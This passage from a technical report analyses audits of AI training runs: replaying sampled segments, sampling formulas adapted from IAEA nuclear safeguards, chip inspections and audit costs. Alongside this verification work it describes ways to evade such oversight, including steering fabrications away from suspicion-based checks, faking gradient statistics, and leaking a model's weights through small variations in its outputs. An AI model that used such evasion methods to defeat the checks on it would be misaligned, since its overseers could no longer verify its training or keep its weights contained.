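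Taps at the edge of a data centre capture little of the training itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose placing them between the machines inside, where they would capture gradients and other intermediate results. Rerunning a training step should then produce messages whose hashes match the ones the tap recorded. This only works if the training repeats exactly, because any difference in a message changes its hash. It also requires a fixed correspondence between the numbers in the computation and the bytes on the cable, which today's communication software doesn't provide. The taps would still miss traffic between chips in the same machine.

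None of these systems is ready for use. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built their device, and it would work only if guards and sensors could ensure that data had no other way out of the building. Even then, a trainer could hide information in the small random variations in a model's answers. In the worst case they considered, 200,000 processors serving customers at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in less than three days.

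## Choosing segments at random or by suspicion

All the sample sizes so far assume that the inspector is equally likely to draw any segment. But some segments may look odd before a replay, perhaps because the weights moved unusually far or the model's error jumped. The inspector could replay those segments instead, which works well if fabricated segments look odd but badly if the trainer knows what the inspector considers odd.

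### Checking the largest updates first

The original proof-of-learning design chose segments by suspicion. For each epoch, Jia and colleagues had the inspector calculate how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and replay the Q segments with the largest movements, where Q depends on how much compute the inspector has. Subtracting one checkpoint from another takes far less compute than replaying a segment, but the inspector needs the weights from every checkpoint, not only those in the sample.

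Jia and colleagues reasoned that honest updates tend to be small, because training overshoots if it takes large steps. They expected that forging a record with less computation than training requires would introduce errors, and that these errors would be easiest to detect in large updates. For example, a record that jumped between two unrelated states would contain one enormous update.

The rule is weak because the trainer, who has the same checkpoints as the inspector, can work out the ranking before committing to the record. If the inspector always replays the 30 largest updates out of 1,000, the trainer knows that the other 970 segments won't be replayed. A public beacon doesn't help, because the rule uses no random value. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that a trainer who knows the rule can steer which updates the inspector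 checks. All seven designers of proof-of-learning co-wrote the paper.

Later designs mostly choose segments at random. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), for example, the inspector picks training stages uniformly at random, using her own secret, which the trainer cannot predict.

### Detection when the chances are unequal

An inspector can also combine suspicion with chance by giving odd-looking segments a higher probability of selection. Let pᵢ be the probability of drawing segment i, and suppose the inspector decides on each segment independently. The audit misses a fabricated segment i with probability 1 − pᵢ, and it misses all of them with the product of these probabilities. Therefore

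detection probability = 1 − ∏ (1 − pᵢ), multiplying over the fabricated segments only

The expected number of replays is the sum of pᵢ over all segments, fabricated or not.

Xia and colleagues used this formula to simulate a sampling scheme that divides a run of 200 steps into four blocks of 50 and draws each step with a probability of 2, 5, 8 and 5 percent in the four blocks respectively. If five steps in the third block were altered, the scheme would draw at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.92⁵, or 34 percent. If the five were in the first block, the probability would be only 10 percent, so a cheater who knows the probabilities will choose that block. Drawing every step with probability 5 percent takes the same number of replays on average and gives a 23 percent chance of detection wherever the five altered steps are.

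The same thing happens in the trillion-parameter run. Suppose the inspector can afford 30 replays on average, the trainer has fabricated 100 of the 1,000 segments, and some test picks out the 100 most suspicious segments. Here are three ways to use the replays:

- Uniform: every segment has a 3 percent chance.
- Suspicion only: each of the 100 suspicious segments has a 30 percent chance, and the rest have none.
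- Split: 15 expected draws are spread over the whole run and 15 over the suspicious group, which gives a 16.5 percent chance inside the group and 1.5 percent outside.

| Fabricated segments in the suspicious group | Uniform | Suspicion only | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 95.2% | 0% | 77.9% |
| 5 of 100 | 95.2% | 83.2% | 90.3% |
| 10 of 100 | 95.2% | 97.2% | 95.8% |
| 30 of 100 | 95.2% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

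The suspicious group makes up a tenth of the run, so by chance it would contain about ten of the fabricated segments. With that many in the group, the three plans' detection probabilities are within two percentage points of one another. Choosing segments by suspicion improves detection if the test puts more fabricated segments in the group than chance would, and worsens it if the trainer can keep them out.

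### Why uniform drawing gives the best guarantee

No other way of choosing 30 segments can guarantee a higher detection probability than uniform drawing, provided that fabricated segments look the same as honest ones. To see why, imagine a trainer who scatters 100 fabricated segments at random. Any 30 different segments have the same 4.0 percent chance of missing all of them, however the inspector chose the 30. No selection rule can therefore catch this trainer more than 96.0 percent of the time. Uniform drawing of exactly 30 segments achieves 96.0 percent against every placement of 100 fabricated segments, so no rule has a better worst case. (The figure in the table is slightly lower, at 95.2 percent, because independent decisions make the number of replays vary.)

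This argument also depends on all segments being equally useful to a cheating provider. Suppose instead that the last 100 segments train on very long documents and take five times as much compute each. The provider can then avoid 100 ordinary segments' worth of compute by fabricating only 20 of the long ones, and 30 uniform draws would catch it only 46 percent of the time.

The remedy is to make pᵢ proportional to what the cheater gains by fabricating segment i. When the probabilities are small, the chance of detection depends mainly on their sum over the fabricated segments. That sum is now proportional to the cheater's total gain, so for a given total gain, it hardly matters which segments the cheater picks. In this example, ordinary segments get a 2.1 percent chance of replay and long ones 10.7 percent. The audit then has a 90 percent chance of catching a cheater who fabricates 20 long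 segments and an 89 percent chance of catching one who fabricates 100 ordinary segments. Because it replays more of the long segments, it uses as much compute as replaying about 73 ordinary segments, instead of 42. With the same compute, uniform draws would have only a 66 percent chance of catching the cheater who fabricates 20 long segments.

For compute savings, the inspector can avoid the problem by asking for segments that all take the same amount of compute. That doesn't help with required safety data, so the inspector needs to sample the segments containing it separately, much as nuclear inspectors divide material into groups before sampling it.

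### A measured test of suspicion

Xia and colleagues tested how well choosing steps by suspicion works on real fine-tuning runs. For every step, the provider reports the model's error on the batch and the distance the weights moved. To score a step, the auditor takes the change in error from the previous step and the distance moved, and measures how far each lies from its median for the run, relative to the typical spread. The score is the sum of the two results. The 15 percent of steps with the highest scores form the suspicious group. About 80 percent of the draws come from this group and the rest from all the steps not yet drawn.

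They altered five steps in each of six 200-step runs of a language model with seven billion parameters. In three runs they quadrupled the learning rate at those steps, and in the other three they skipped the updates. Then they calculated the chance of drawing at least one altered step:

| Sampling and alteration | Altered steps in the suspicious group | Detection with 10 draws | Draws needed for 90% |
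|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, either alteration | – | 23% | 74 |
| Weighted, learning rate quadrupled (3 runs) | 3 of 5 in each run | 64% | 19 |
| Weighted, updates skipped (1 run) | 1 of 5 | 30% | 33 |
| Weighted, updates skipped (2 runs) | 0 of 5 | 5% | 92 |

Weighted drawing was better than uniform drawing if the suspicious group contained even one altered step, but considerably worse if it contained none. Xia and colleagues also calculated that if the altered steps' reported signals looked ordinary, the suspicious group would contain none of those steps, and 90 percent detection would again need 92 draws.

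Xia and colleagues also timed complete audits of a smaller model. For five steps with a quadrupled learning rate, the number of draws fell from 37 to 12 and the audit took 49 percent less time. Time fell by less than the number of draws, partly because replays may overlap and repeat work. For five skipped updates, the number of draws rose from 37 to 46 and the audit took 38 percent longer. To find these numbers of draws, they had to know which steps they had altered. A real inspector doesn't know this, so can't tell whether 19 draws are enough or 92 are necessary.

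Replay discourages false signals somewhat, because the auditor recalculates the signals for every step replayed. In one random audit, the recorded weight movement for a step was zero, but the auditor measured 0.085 on replay and rejected the run. This check covers only the replayed steps. The auditor can rely more on signals calculated directly from committed checkpoints, such as the distance between them.

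### Testing every segment for memorised data

Another approach is to run a cheap test on every segment and keep replay for those that fail. Choi and colleagues proposed such a test in 2023, based on a temporary effect of training: a model does unusually well on data it has just seen. They defined the memorisation of a data point as

memorisation = average error on held-out data − error on the data point

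Held-out data is data the trainer set aside and did not train on. Suppose the average error on it falls from 3.00 to 2.98 during a segment, while the error on one of the segment's own documents falls from 3.00 to 2.90. The document's memorisation rises from 0 to 0.08, because its error fell by 0.08 more than the held-out average. If the trainer used the declared data, most documents should show a similar rise in the segment where they appear. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 and in models from the Pythia family, where it was clearer in larger models. It was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

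The test can also give an upper bound on how much of a segment's data the trainer skipped. The inspector finds the 10th percentile of jumps for held-out data. Skipped documents should behave like held-out data, so about 10 percent of them should fall below this level too. If only 2 percent of all the segment's documents do, the trainer can have skipped at most about 2/10, or 20 percent. In experiments that left out 5, 50 or 95 percent of a segment's data, this estimate consistently separated honest segments from tampered ones using only 1 percent of the data. A high estimate doesn't prove that the trainer skipped anything, so the inspector uses it only to choose segments for replay.

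The test takes little compute because it measures errors without calculating gradients. Choi and colleagues assume that this takes a third as much compute as training on the same data. For each segment, the inspector measures the model's errors on four samples, each 1 percent of the segment's size: the segment's own data at the starting checkpoint and at the end checkpoint, held-out data, and data from the whole run. The total is 4 × 1 percent × 1/3, or about 1.3 percent of the training compute. In the illustrative run, testing all 1,000 segments takes about as much compute as replaying 13 of them.

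In their full procedure, a segment goes on the list for replay if it shows any of these signs:

- The data doesn't match the checkpoint better than randomly chosen training data does.
- The trainer might have skipped more than an agreed share of the data.
- The error on held-out data jumps suddenly.
- The weights moved much more or less than in neighbouring segments.

They also add some segments at random, because any search for outliers fails if the trainer adds undeclared data to every segment. The weights then move further throughout the run, and no segment stands out from its neighbours. Replaying a few random segments would reveal the undeclared data.

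### What the cheap tests miss

The memorisation test cannot find undeclared data, because the inspector doesn't know which documents to test. It also shows only that the model saw the declared data, not that the trainer processed it as declared. Su and colleagues measured how much this matters by tampering with the training of Qwen3-4B as strongly as each of several checks allowed. Under a version of the memorisation test, they could still change 86 of 100 chosen answers, the same number as with no check. Their own replay comparison reduced this to zero. But they used the memorisation test alone, whereas Choi and colleagues always meant to combine it with replay.

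Statistics about gradients have a similar weakness. SciCheck's screen examines at least 15 statistics for every batch, including the share of the gradient that points in a consistent direction. The screen is good at catching one kind of tampering, in which a fraction s of the gradient's entries have the wrong sign. The consistent share then falls to (1 − 2s)² of its normal value, so it falls to 16 percent when 30 percent of the signs are wrong. Nguyen and colleagues caught every run with at least 30 percent of the signs wrong, but few of those with 10 percent wrong.

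Fabricated runs, with statistics copied from genuine training, were harder to detect. Nguyen and colleagues measured how often three statistical detectors rated a randomly chosen fabricated run as more anomalous than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would score 50 percent, and none of the three scored above 56 percent on any network. One of them scored 98 percent or more on two of the networks when the tampering consisted of corrupted training labels. The failure is therefore specific to fabrication, and no choice of threshold can fix it.

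Building SciCheck's screen also takes a full reference run, which rules it out for a frontier model. The memorisation test and the distances between checkpoints don't require a reference run and are useful for finding careless cheating and honest mistakes. A clean result from them shouldn't reduce the number of random replays, however.

### A uniform floor with extra draws

The safest way to combine the two methods is to draw a uniform sample large enough to meet the detection target alone, and then add segments chosen on suspicion. To detect a fabricated share of 10 percent with 95 percent probability, the inspector draws 29 segments uniformly from the whole run, including those that look normal.

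Extra draws help most when the trainer fabricated few segments. Suppose only five were fabricated. The 29 uniform draws have a 14 percent chance of finding at least one. If all five are among the 100 most suspicious segments, 20 extra random draws from that group raise the chance to about 73 percent. If none are in that group, the chance stays at 14 percent, whereas 20 more uniform draws would have raised it to 22 percent. The inspector can accept that risk because the original target is still met.

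The size of the extra sample depends on the false-alarm rate of the low-compute tests. A test that flags 1 percent of honest segments would add about ten replays to the audit of an honest run. If it flags more segments than the inspector can replay, the inspector should choose among them at random, using a value released after the commitment.

A failed replay counts as evidence whether the segment was chosen at random or by suspicion. But if all the replays pass, the inspector should base the statement of confidence only on the segments drawn uniformly at random. Forty-nine passing replays that include 20 from a suspicious group rule out less fabrication elsewhere in the run than 49 uniform draws would.

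### Secret or published selection rules

If the inspector keeps the selection rule secret and the trainer scatters 100 fabricated segments at random, the split plan would succeed about 95 percent of the time. If the rule leaks and the trainer avoids the suspicious group, its success rate drops to 77.9 percent. Uniform drawing succeeds 95.2 percent of the time in both cases.

A secret rule for choosing segments could realistically leak. Shavit argued that verification must withstand government hacking groups willing to attack software, hardware and supply chains. Even without a leak, a trainer could guess the rule from the segments chosen in several audits. Secrecy also prevents honest trainers from checking that the inspector followed a rule, rather than picking segments to cause trouble or learn commercial secrets.

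Publishing the rule doesn't have to help the cheater. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) studies a similar problem, in which guards protect several targets on a random schedule that the attacker may or may not be able to observe. It proves that, under a natural restriction on the game, a schedule that is best against an attacker who can observe it is also an equilibrium strategy against one who can't. The guards then don't need to know which kind of attacker they face. But the result can fail when the attacker can hit several targets, as a trainer who fabricates many segments does.

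The argument about random scattering fills this gap for uniform drawing. When segments are equally useful and fabricated ones look like honest ones, 30 uniform draws guarantee a 96.0 percent chance of detection, and no other rule does better with 30 draws against a trainer who scatters fabrications at random. The inspector therefore loses nothing by announcing that the draw will be uniform, as long as the random value stays unknown until the record is final.

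A trainer who knows the rule for the extra draws, however, can try to avoid looking suspicious. Still, registering the rule in advance, as Xia and colleagues do, lets everyone check that the inspector followed it. To keep the rule secret during training, an inspector could publish only a hash of it beforehand and reveal the rule after the draw. The trainer could then confirm that the inspector hadn't changed it to target particular segments. The inspector would need a new rule for each audit to maintain this secrecy, but a leak would affect only the extra draws.

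## Adapting the IAEA's sampling rules for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors face much the same planning problem as the inspector of a training run. A plant's operator declares thousands of containers of uranium or plutonium, and may have emptied a few without recording it. Inspectors can measure only some of the containers, so the agency has rules for how many to measure and how to divide the work between quick instruments and precise ones. Most of the arithmetic also applies to training runs, but some of the physics behind it does not.

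### From a bomb's worth of material to a number of items

The IAEA starts from a significant quantity, which it defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium, it is measured by the content of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction), and is 25 kg in highly enriched uranium and 75 kg in less enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses in manufacturing.

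Inspectors then sort the declared items into strata. A stratum is a group of items with similar physical and chemical properties, whose declared contents rest on the same accounting method. Fresh fuel and spent fuel, for example, go into different strata. Within a stratum, the agency treats every item as holding the same amount, x. If M is the amount to be detected, usually one significant quantity, a state has to falsify at least

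D = M / x, rounded up

items to obtain it. A technical manual by the IAEA (1982) has an example with 360 items of mixed oxide powder, each containing 0.375 kg of plutonium. Since 8 / 0.375 is 21.3, a state would have to empty 22 of them.

### The agency's formula

Suppose inspectors measure n of the N items in a stratum. Any particular falsified item has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, so it escapes with probability 1 − n/N. If the D falsified items escaped independently of one another, all of them would escape with probability

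β = (1 − n/N)ᴰ

Taking the D-th root of both sides gives 1 − n/N = β^(1/D), and rearranging gives the agency's formula:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

For the plutonium powder and a 95 percent chance of detection, n is 46. (The 1982 manual doesn't round D up, and gets 48.)

The escapes are not quite independent. Once one falsified item has escaped, the n measurements all fall among the other N − 1 items, so the next falsified item is slightly more likely to be measured. The formula ignores this and therefore errs on the side of too many measurements. For 1,000 items with ten defects and β = 5 percent, it gives 1,000 × (1 − 0.05^0.1) = 258.9, or 259 measurements, while the exact calculation gives 258. The IAEA also derived a closer approximation,

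n = ½ × (1 − β^(1/D)) × (2N − D + 1)

which gives 257.7 and so rounds up to the exact answer.

The simple formula for replay audits gives 299 in the same case. The agency's formula works much better when the sample is a large part of the whole, because it assumes that no item is drawn twice. For a run of 1,000 segments and 95 percent detection, it exceeds the exact answer by at most two replays for every fabrication size considered so far, from one segment to 250. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact sample is at most three items smaller than the agency's in all cases relevant to safeguards, and noted that the saving is attractive when each sample is expensive. Replaying a segment of the trillion-parameter run takes 1,470 chip-days, so an inspector of training runs should use the exact formula and keep the agency's for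 quick estimates.

### How likely detection has to be

The IAEA sometimes aims for a detection probability below 95 percent. Its 2001 glossary gave 90 percent as the "high" detection probability and 20 percent as the "low" one, and its 2022 glossary adds a medium level of 50 percent. For ten defects among 1,000 items, the formula gives 23 measurements at the low level, 67 at the medium and 206 at the high.

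The agency can justify a level as low as 20 percent because sampling is only one of its tools. It also uses seals and cameras to guard material between visits, and it can reduce its checks at some facilities once it has concluded that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. An inspector of training runs could justify a low level only if other evidence, such as monitoring of the trainer's chips, already made fabrication difficult.

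These levels are also targets for choosing the sample. The agency may achieve a lower detection probability, because inspectors have to select a falsified item and then recognise it as false. The IAEA calls the chances of these two events the selection probability and the identification probability. For replay, the identification probability is q, the chance that a fabricated segment fails once the inspector has drawn it.

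### Gross, partial and bias defects

How easily inspectors recognise a false item depends on how much is missing from it. The IAEA distinguishes three sizes of defect:

- A gross defect is an item from which all or most of the declared material is missing.
- A partial defect is an item from which some fraction is missing and some remains.
- A bias defect is an item from which only a small fraction is missing.

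Bevill, Krieger and colleagues describe the IAEA's test in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*. An item counts as defective if its measured content falls short of the declared content by more than three times the instrument's typical error. An instrument with a typical error of 5 percent therefore flags only measured shortfalls above 15 percent, and it flags an item missing a tenth of its material about 13 percent of the time. An instrument with a typical error of 0.5 percent would flag the same item practically every time.

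A state can therefore take a lot of material from a few items, which inspectors are unlikely to select, or a little from many items, where inspectors are unlikely to notice the loss. The agency calculates the detection probability for a range of such choices and reports the lowest. An inspector of training runs should do the same. Suppose the trainer wants to skip ten segments' worth of work, and the inspector replays 50 of the 1,000 segments. If the trainer skips ten whole segments, the inspector has a 40 percent chance of finding at least one. Skipping a tenth of the work in 100 segments is safer for the trainer only if each of those segments would fail replay less than about a tenth of the time. In general, spreading a fabrication over ten times as many segments helps the trainer only if it makes each one about ten times less likely to fail replay.

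### Many quick measurements and a few precise ones

Precise measurements are expensive, but inspectors need fewer of them because a state that takes only a little from each item must take from more items. The 1982 manual gives an example with 12,000 items, each containing 20 kg of uranium, and a goal amount of 1,500 kg. A state that emptied items completely would need 75 of them, and 470 quick measurements would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Suppose the quick instrument always detects a shortfall of more than 20 percent and never a smaller one. To avoid detection by that instrument, the state must take no more than 4 kg per item, so it must falsify at least 375 items. The IAEA calculates that 96 precise measurements then give the same 95 percent chance.

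In *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann extend this to a series of instruments, each more sensitive than the last and used on a smaller sample. The IAEA calls such a plan "nested".

By the same arithmetic, adding a quick test would greatly reduce the number of exact replays needed. Under the agency's formula, an inspector who relies on replay alone needs 259 replays to have a 95 percent chance of catching a trainer who skipped ten segments' worth of work. If a quick test of the same 259 segments always caught a segment missing more than a fifth of its work, the trainer would have to spread the omission over at least 50 segments, and 59 exact replays would be enough. If the quick test caught only segments missing more than half their work, the inspector would need 140 exact replays.

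Quick tests of training segments can't yet reduce the number of random replays needed, because no known quick test, including the memorisation test, is reliable enough against a trainer who is trying to pass it.

To detect bias defects, the agency's statisticians have studied plans that test single items and also add up the differences between declared and measured values across a stratum (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2023, *The effectiveness of sampling plans*). The total reveals many small shortfalls better than item-by-item tests do. Replay audits could similarly combine mismatches across segments. Suppose honest segments have an average mismatch of 0.10 with a typical spread of 0.03, and slight tampering throughout the run raises the average to 0.12. Few segments would exceed a tolerance of 0.19, but the average of 29 replays has a spread of only 0.03/√29, or 0.0056, so an increase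 of 0.02 would stand out. This works only if honest mismatches vary independently. If the inspector's chips differ from the trainer's in a way that raises every mismatch, averaging doesn't remove the error, and an honest trainer could look guilty.

### Translating the rules

| Nuclear inspection | Audit of a training run |
|---|---|
| Item, such as a cylinder of uranium | Segment |
| Goal amount, usually one significant quantity | Smallest fabrication worth catching |
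| Stratum | Phase of training whose segments resemble one another |
| Gross defect | Segment with little or no genuine training; the distance the weights moved may already give it away |
| Partial defect | Segment with some steps or data skipped; a memorisation test may reveal it, and replay usually will |
| Bias defect | Segment with a few changed documents or slightly altered updates; only replay with a tight tolerance will reveal it |

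Training phases are natural strata because developers often change the data, document length or training method partway through a run. Each change can alter how much compute a segment takes and how closely an honest replay matches the record, so each phase may need its own tolerance as well as its own sample.

### An example with two phases

Take the earlier example of a run whose last 100 segments, with very long documents, need five times as much compute as the other 900. Call the compute of an ordinary segment one unit, so the whole run takes 1,400 units. The inspector wants a 95 percent chance of catching a provider that skips 100 units of work. The agency's method sizes the sample in each phase as if the provider took the whole amount from that phase:

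| Phase | Segments (N) | Units per segment (x) | Segments needed to skip 100 units (D) | Replays (n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary documents | 900 | 1 | 100 | 27 |
| Long documents | 100 | 5 | 20 | 14 |

The 41 replays take 27 + 14 × 5 = 97 units of compute, or about 7 percent of the run.

The provider might try to weaken the audit by splitting the skipped work evenly between the two phases, skipping 50 ordinary segments and ten long ones. The ordinary sample then has a 21 percent chance of missing all 50, and the long sample has a 20 percent chance of missing all ten. Both samples fail 4.3 percent of the time, so the audit catches the provider 95.7 percent of the time. It would catch the provider 96.0 percent of the time if all the skipped work were in ordinary segments, and 96.6 percent if it were all in long ones.

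The IAEA proved that this holds for any division among any number of strata, as long as inspectors recognise every defect they measure. A state that takes a share w of the goal amount from one stratum escapes detection there with probability β^w. The shares add up to one, so multiplying these probabilities gives an overall probability of β.

The guarantee is weaker with real instruments and whole containers. Bevill and colleagues analyzed an example uranium enrichment plant with three strata, where taking a significant quantity from any single stratum had at least a 13.2 percent chance of being detected. Combining two strata reduced that chance to 11.2 percent. The diverter did best by emptying one cylinder of enriched uranium almost completely, which yielded 80 percent of the goal amount, and taking the rest from cylinders of depleted uranium. Inspectors measured 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders,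 so they had an 8.8 percent chance of measuring the emptied one. In a plutonium example with four strata, combining strata lowered the minimum detection probability from 90.8 to 84.6 percent. An inspector who divides a training run into phases should therefore also calculate the detection probability for combinations of phases, especially if the trainer needs only a few segments.

### Items of unequal weight

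The formula assumes that all items in a stratum hold the same amount of material. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, wrote that this assumption is generally wrong to some extent, and they worked out how to adjust the sample sizes for one diversion strategy. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans*, modelled a state that takes everything from as few items as possible. The number of items the state must falsify, and therefore the sample size inspectors need, then depends on how much each item holds.

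The two-phase run shows how much the assumption can reduce the chance of detection. If the inspector puts all 1,000 segments in one stratum, the average segment takes 1.4 units, so skipping 100 units seems to require fabricating 72 segments. The formula then gives 41 replays, the same number as before. But a provider can skip 100 units by fabricating only 20 of the long segments, and 41 draws from the whole run would catch that just 57 percent of the time. The compute needed for the separate samples would cover about 69 draws from the whole run, which would still catch the provider only 76 percent of the time.

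Segments within each phase will still vary somewhat in compute. To allow for this, a cautious inspector can rank the segments by compute and count from the largest down until the total reaches the goal amount. Suppose 90 of the 900 ordinary segments take two units each and the rest take slightly less than one, so that the average is still one. A provider could then skip 100 units by fabricating only 50 segments, so the inspector should use D = 50 instead of 100, which raises the sample in that phase from 27 to 53.

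### Where the analogy fails

Nuclear material doesn't vanish, so for each accounting period inspectors can add a plant's receipts and production to its opening stock, subtract its shipments and losses, and compare the result with the material actually there. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for". It should be zero in a plant that only stores and moves separate items, and within the measurement error in a plant that processes powders or liquids. A state that removes plutonium must therefore either leave a shortage in the accounts or declare items that contain less plutonium than recorded.

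A training record has no such balance. A trainer can fabricate a segment without creating a shortage of anything, and every later segment can still replay correctly. The closest thing to a conserved quantity is chip time, because an hour that a chip spends on undeclared work is unavailable to the declared run. But computing leaves no material to measure afterwards, so someone has to record how the chips are used while they are running.

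There is also no agreed significant quantity for training. Even the nuclear values are disputed. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) repeated a proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. If the goal amount for the plutonium powder fell from 8 kg to 1 kg, a state would need to empty only three of the 360 items, and inspectors would have to measure 228 instead of 46. Both sides of that dispute are estimating how much metal a bomb requires, whereas inspectors of training runs would first have to agree on what harm they are trying to prevent.

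Compute is a poor substitute for kilograms when that harm is a change in the model's behaviour. One kilogram of weapons-grade plutonium is as useful to a bomb-maker as another, but two segments that take the same compute can have very different effects on a model. A few hundred planted documents in one segment might create a backdoor, while skipping a hundred other segments might make the model only slightly worse. If one segment is enough to cause the harm, the agency's formula doesn't help, because it too requires replaying 95 percent of the run. Strata help only if the inspector knows in advance where the important segments are, as with a block of required safety data.

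The agency also knows its instruments' errors far better, because it estimates them from paired measurements that operators and inspectors have made over many inspections. Nobody has a comparable history of honest and dishonest replays at the scale of a frontier model, so any value of q in a plan for such a run is partly a guess.

The inspector of a training run has one advantage over a nuclear inspector, because a trainer who has committed to a record can't repair it before the inspector arrives. A state can borrow material from another plant to cover a shortage while inspectors are present, and the IAEA sometimes inspects several plants at once to prevent this.

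### Counting chips instead of segments

Shavit applied the same idea to AI chips in 2023. Chips are more like nuclear material than training segments are, because inspectors can count chips and each has a serial number. In his plan, an inspector confirms the serial number of each sampled chip, reads the fingerprints of model weights in its log, and looks for signs of physical tampering.

Let C be the number of chips, a the operations each can perform in a day, and H the operations in the forbidden part of a run that lasts T days. The inspector completes a round of inspections every P days, and each chip logs v fingerprints a day on average. The share of chips that provide evidence in a round is

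g = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−vP))

The first factor is the number of chips the run needs, H/(aT), divided by the total. The second is the chance that a chip logs at least one fingerprint during the round, which is 95 percent for 0.1 fingerprints a day and 30 days. The number of chips to sample in each round is then

s ≥ ln β / ln(1 − g) × P / T

The ratio of logarithms is the simple formula for sampling with replacement. The factor P/T spreads the work over the run, since a run that lasts longer than one round gives the inspector several chances to catch it. When g is small, the length of the run cancels out. With 90 percent detection and the values above, the result is roughly

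chips sampled per year = 885 × C / (chip-days in the run)

Shavit used his formula to estimate the workforce for a worldwide system. He assumed ten million chips, more than five times the global stock in 2022, each three times as fast as an H100. The system would have to detect a training run of about 10²⁵ operations, the size projected for a 280-billion-parameter model. Such a run takes about 38,200 chip-days, so spread over a year it would occupy about 105 of the ten million chips. Detecting it would require about 232,000 chip samples a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the system would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The IAEA's formula gives nearly the same number of samples, about 230,000, if 99 of the ten million chips hold evidence.

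Chip stocks and the largest training runs have both grown since 2023. The number of samples required rises in proportion to the world's total computing capacity and falls in proportion to the size of the run. With 50 million chips of the same speed, a run of 10²⁵ operations would require about 1.16 million samples and 1,160 inspectors a year, four times the IAEA's workforce in 2021. A run the size of the trillion-parameter example, at 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, would require about 90,000 samples and 90 inspectors.

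## Working out the compute and storage cost

Replaying segments uses the inspector's chip time, and saving checkpoints uses the trainer's storage. Shorter segments reduce the chip time needed for replays but increase the storage needed for checkpoints, so the inspector and trainer need to agree on the segment length.

### Shorter segments mean less replay and more storage

For 95 percent detection, the inspector has to replay about 3/D of the run when the number of fabricated segments, D, is large. If the fabricated share stays the same, shorter segments raise D and so reduce the part of the run to replay. Here is what that means for the trillion-parameter run when the inspector wants to catch a fabricated share of 1 percent:

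| | 1,000 segments of 200 steps | 10,000 segments of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated segments | 10 | 100 |
| Replays | 258 | 294 |
| Share of the run replayed | 25.8% | 2.9% |
| Replay compute, in H100-days | 379,000 | 43,000 |
| Checkpoints to store | 15 PB | 150 PB |

The difference in compute determines how large a trusted cluster the inspector needs. With 1,000 chips, the replays would take more than a year in the left-hand plan and six weeks in the right-hand one. A much smaller cluster might not work, because holding one 15 TB checkpoint in memory takes at least 188 H100s with 80 GB each.

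The 2.9 percent figure applies only to fabrications that take up 1 percent of the run no matter how finely the inspector divides it, not to tampering concentrated in one short stretch.

### Saving, loading and calibration

Shavit named three ongoing overheads of a scheme like this: the time lost when training pauses to save its state, the storage for checkpoints until the inspection, and the compute for replay. He expected all three to grow in proportion to the trainer's total compute.

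Suppose saving each checkpoint pauses all 14,700 chips for ten seconds, which requires writing 1.5 TB per second. At $2 per chip-hour, each pause costs about $80. A thousand pauses lengthen a 100-day run by 0.1 percent, and 10,000 lengthen it by 1.2 percent.

Hashing takes almost no compute by comparison. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one H100 can hash 80 to 120 GB per second, so a single chip would take about 150 seconds to hash 15 TB. If every chip hashes its own part of the checkpoint, the job takes about a hundredth of a second.

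Storage is the main cost. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that storing 81 TB costs about $50,000 a year, or $617 per terabyte. If the trainer keeps a checkpoint for 100 days on average (50 during training and 50 during the audit), storing it costs about $2,500.

The inspector has several costs besides the replay itself:

- **Loading.** Each replay needs the checkpoints at both ends of the segment, 30 TB in all. At an assumed 100 GB per second, this takes five minutes. A 20-step replay takes 3.5 hours on 1,000 chips, so loading adds about 2 percent, but a one-step replay takes under 11 minutes, and loading adds almost half.
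- **Slower hardware.** A small cluster, or one with different chips, may need more chip-hours per step than the original. If it needs twice as many, the replay bill doubles.
- **Several inspectors.** If five inspectors each repeat every replay, the bill is five times as large.
- **Calibration.** The honest replays that set the tolerance add about five segments for each type of chip.
- **Comparison.** Su and colleagues needed 7.3 seconds to work out the percentiles for 24.9 million gradient entries. At that speed, a trillion entries would take 82 hours per segment.

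Sampling solves the last problem. Su and colleagues found that 200,000 randomly chosen entries gave nearly the same limits in 0.035 seconds. They calculated that a sample of this size keeps each percentile within about half a percentage point of its true rank, with 99 percent confidence. The sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the model, as with drawing segments.

### A formula for the total

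Let C be the cost of the training run, v the number of inspectors who repeat each replay, w the inspector's chip cost per step relative to the trainer's, b the number of calibration replays, and S the cost of saving and storing one checkpoint. Leaving out loading, which is small for segments of 20 steps or more,

total cost = (n × v + b) × w × C / K + K × S

Doubling K roughly halves the first term and doubles the second. The total is lowest when the two are about equal, at

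K ≈ √((n × v + b) × w × C / S)

For the illustrative run, C is $71 million and S is about $2,600. With one inspector, equally efficient hardware, five calibration replays and a target of f = 1 percent, the best K is about 2,800. The minimum is shallow, so a rounder number does just as well:

| Segments | Steps in each | Replays for detection | Checkpoints | Replay cost | Checkpoint cost | Total, as a share of training cost |
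|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 225 | 7.5 PB | $32.5m | $1.3m | 48% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 258 | 15 PB | $18.6m | $2.6m | 30% |
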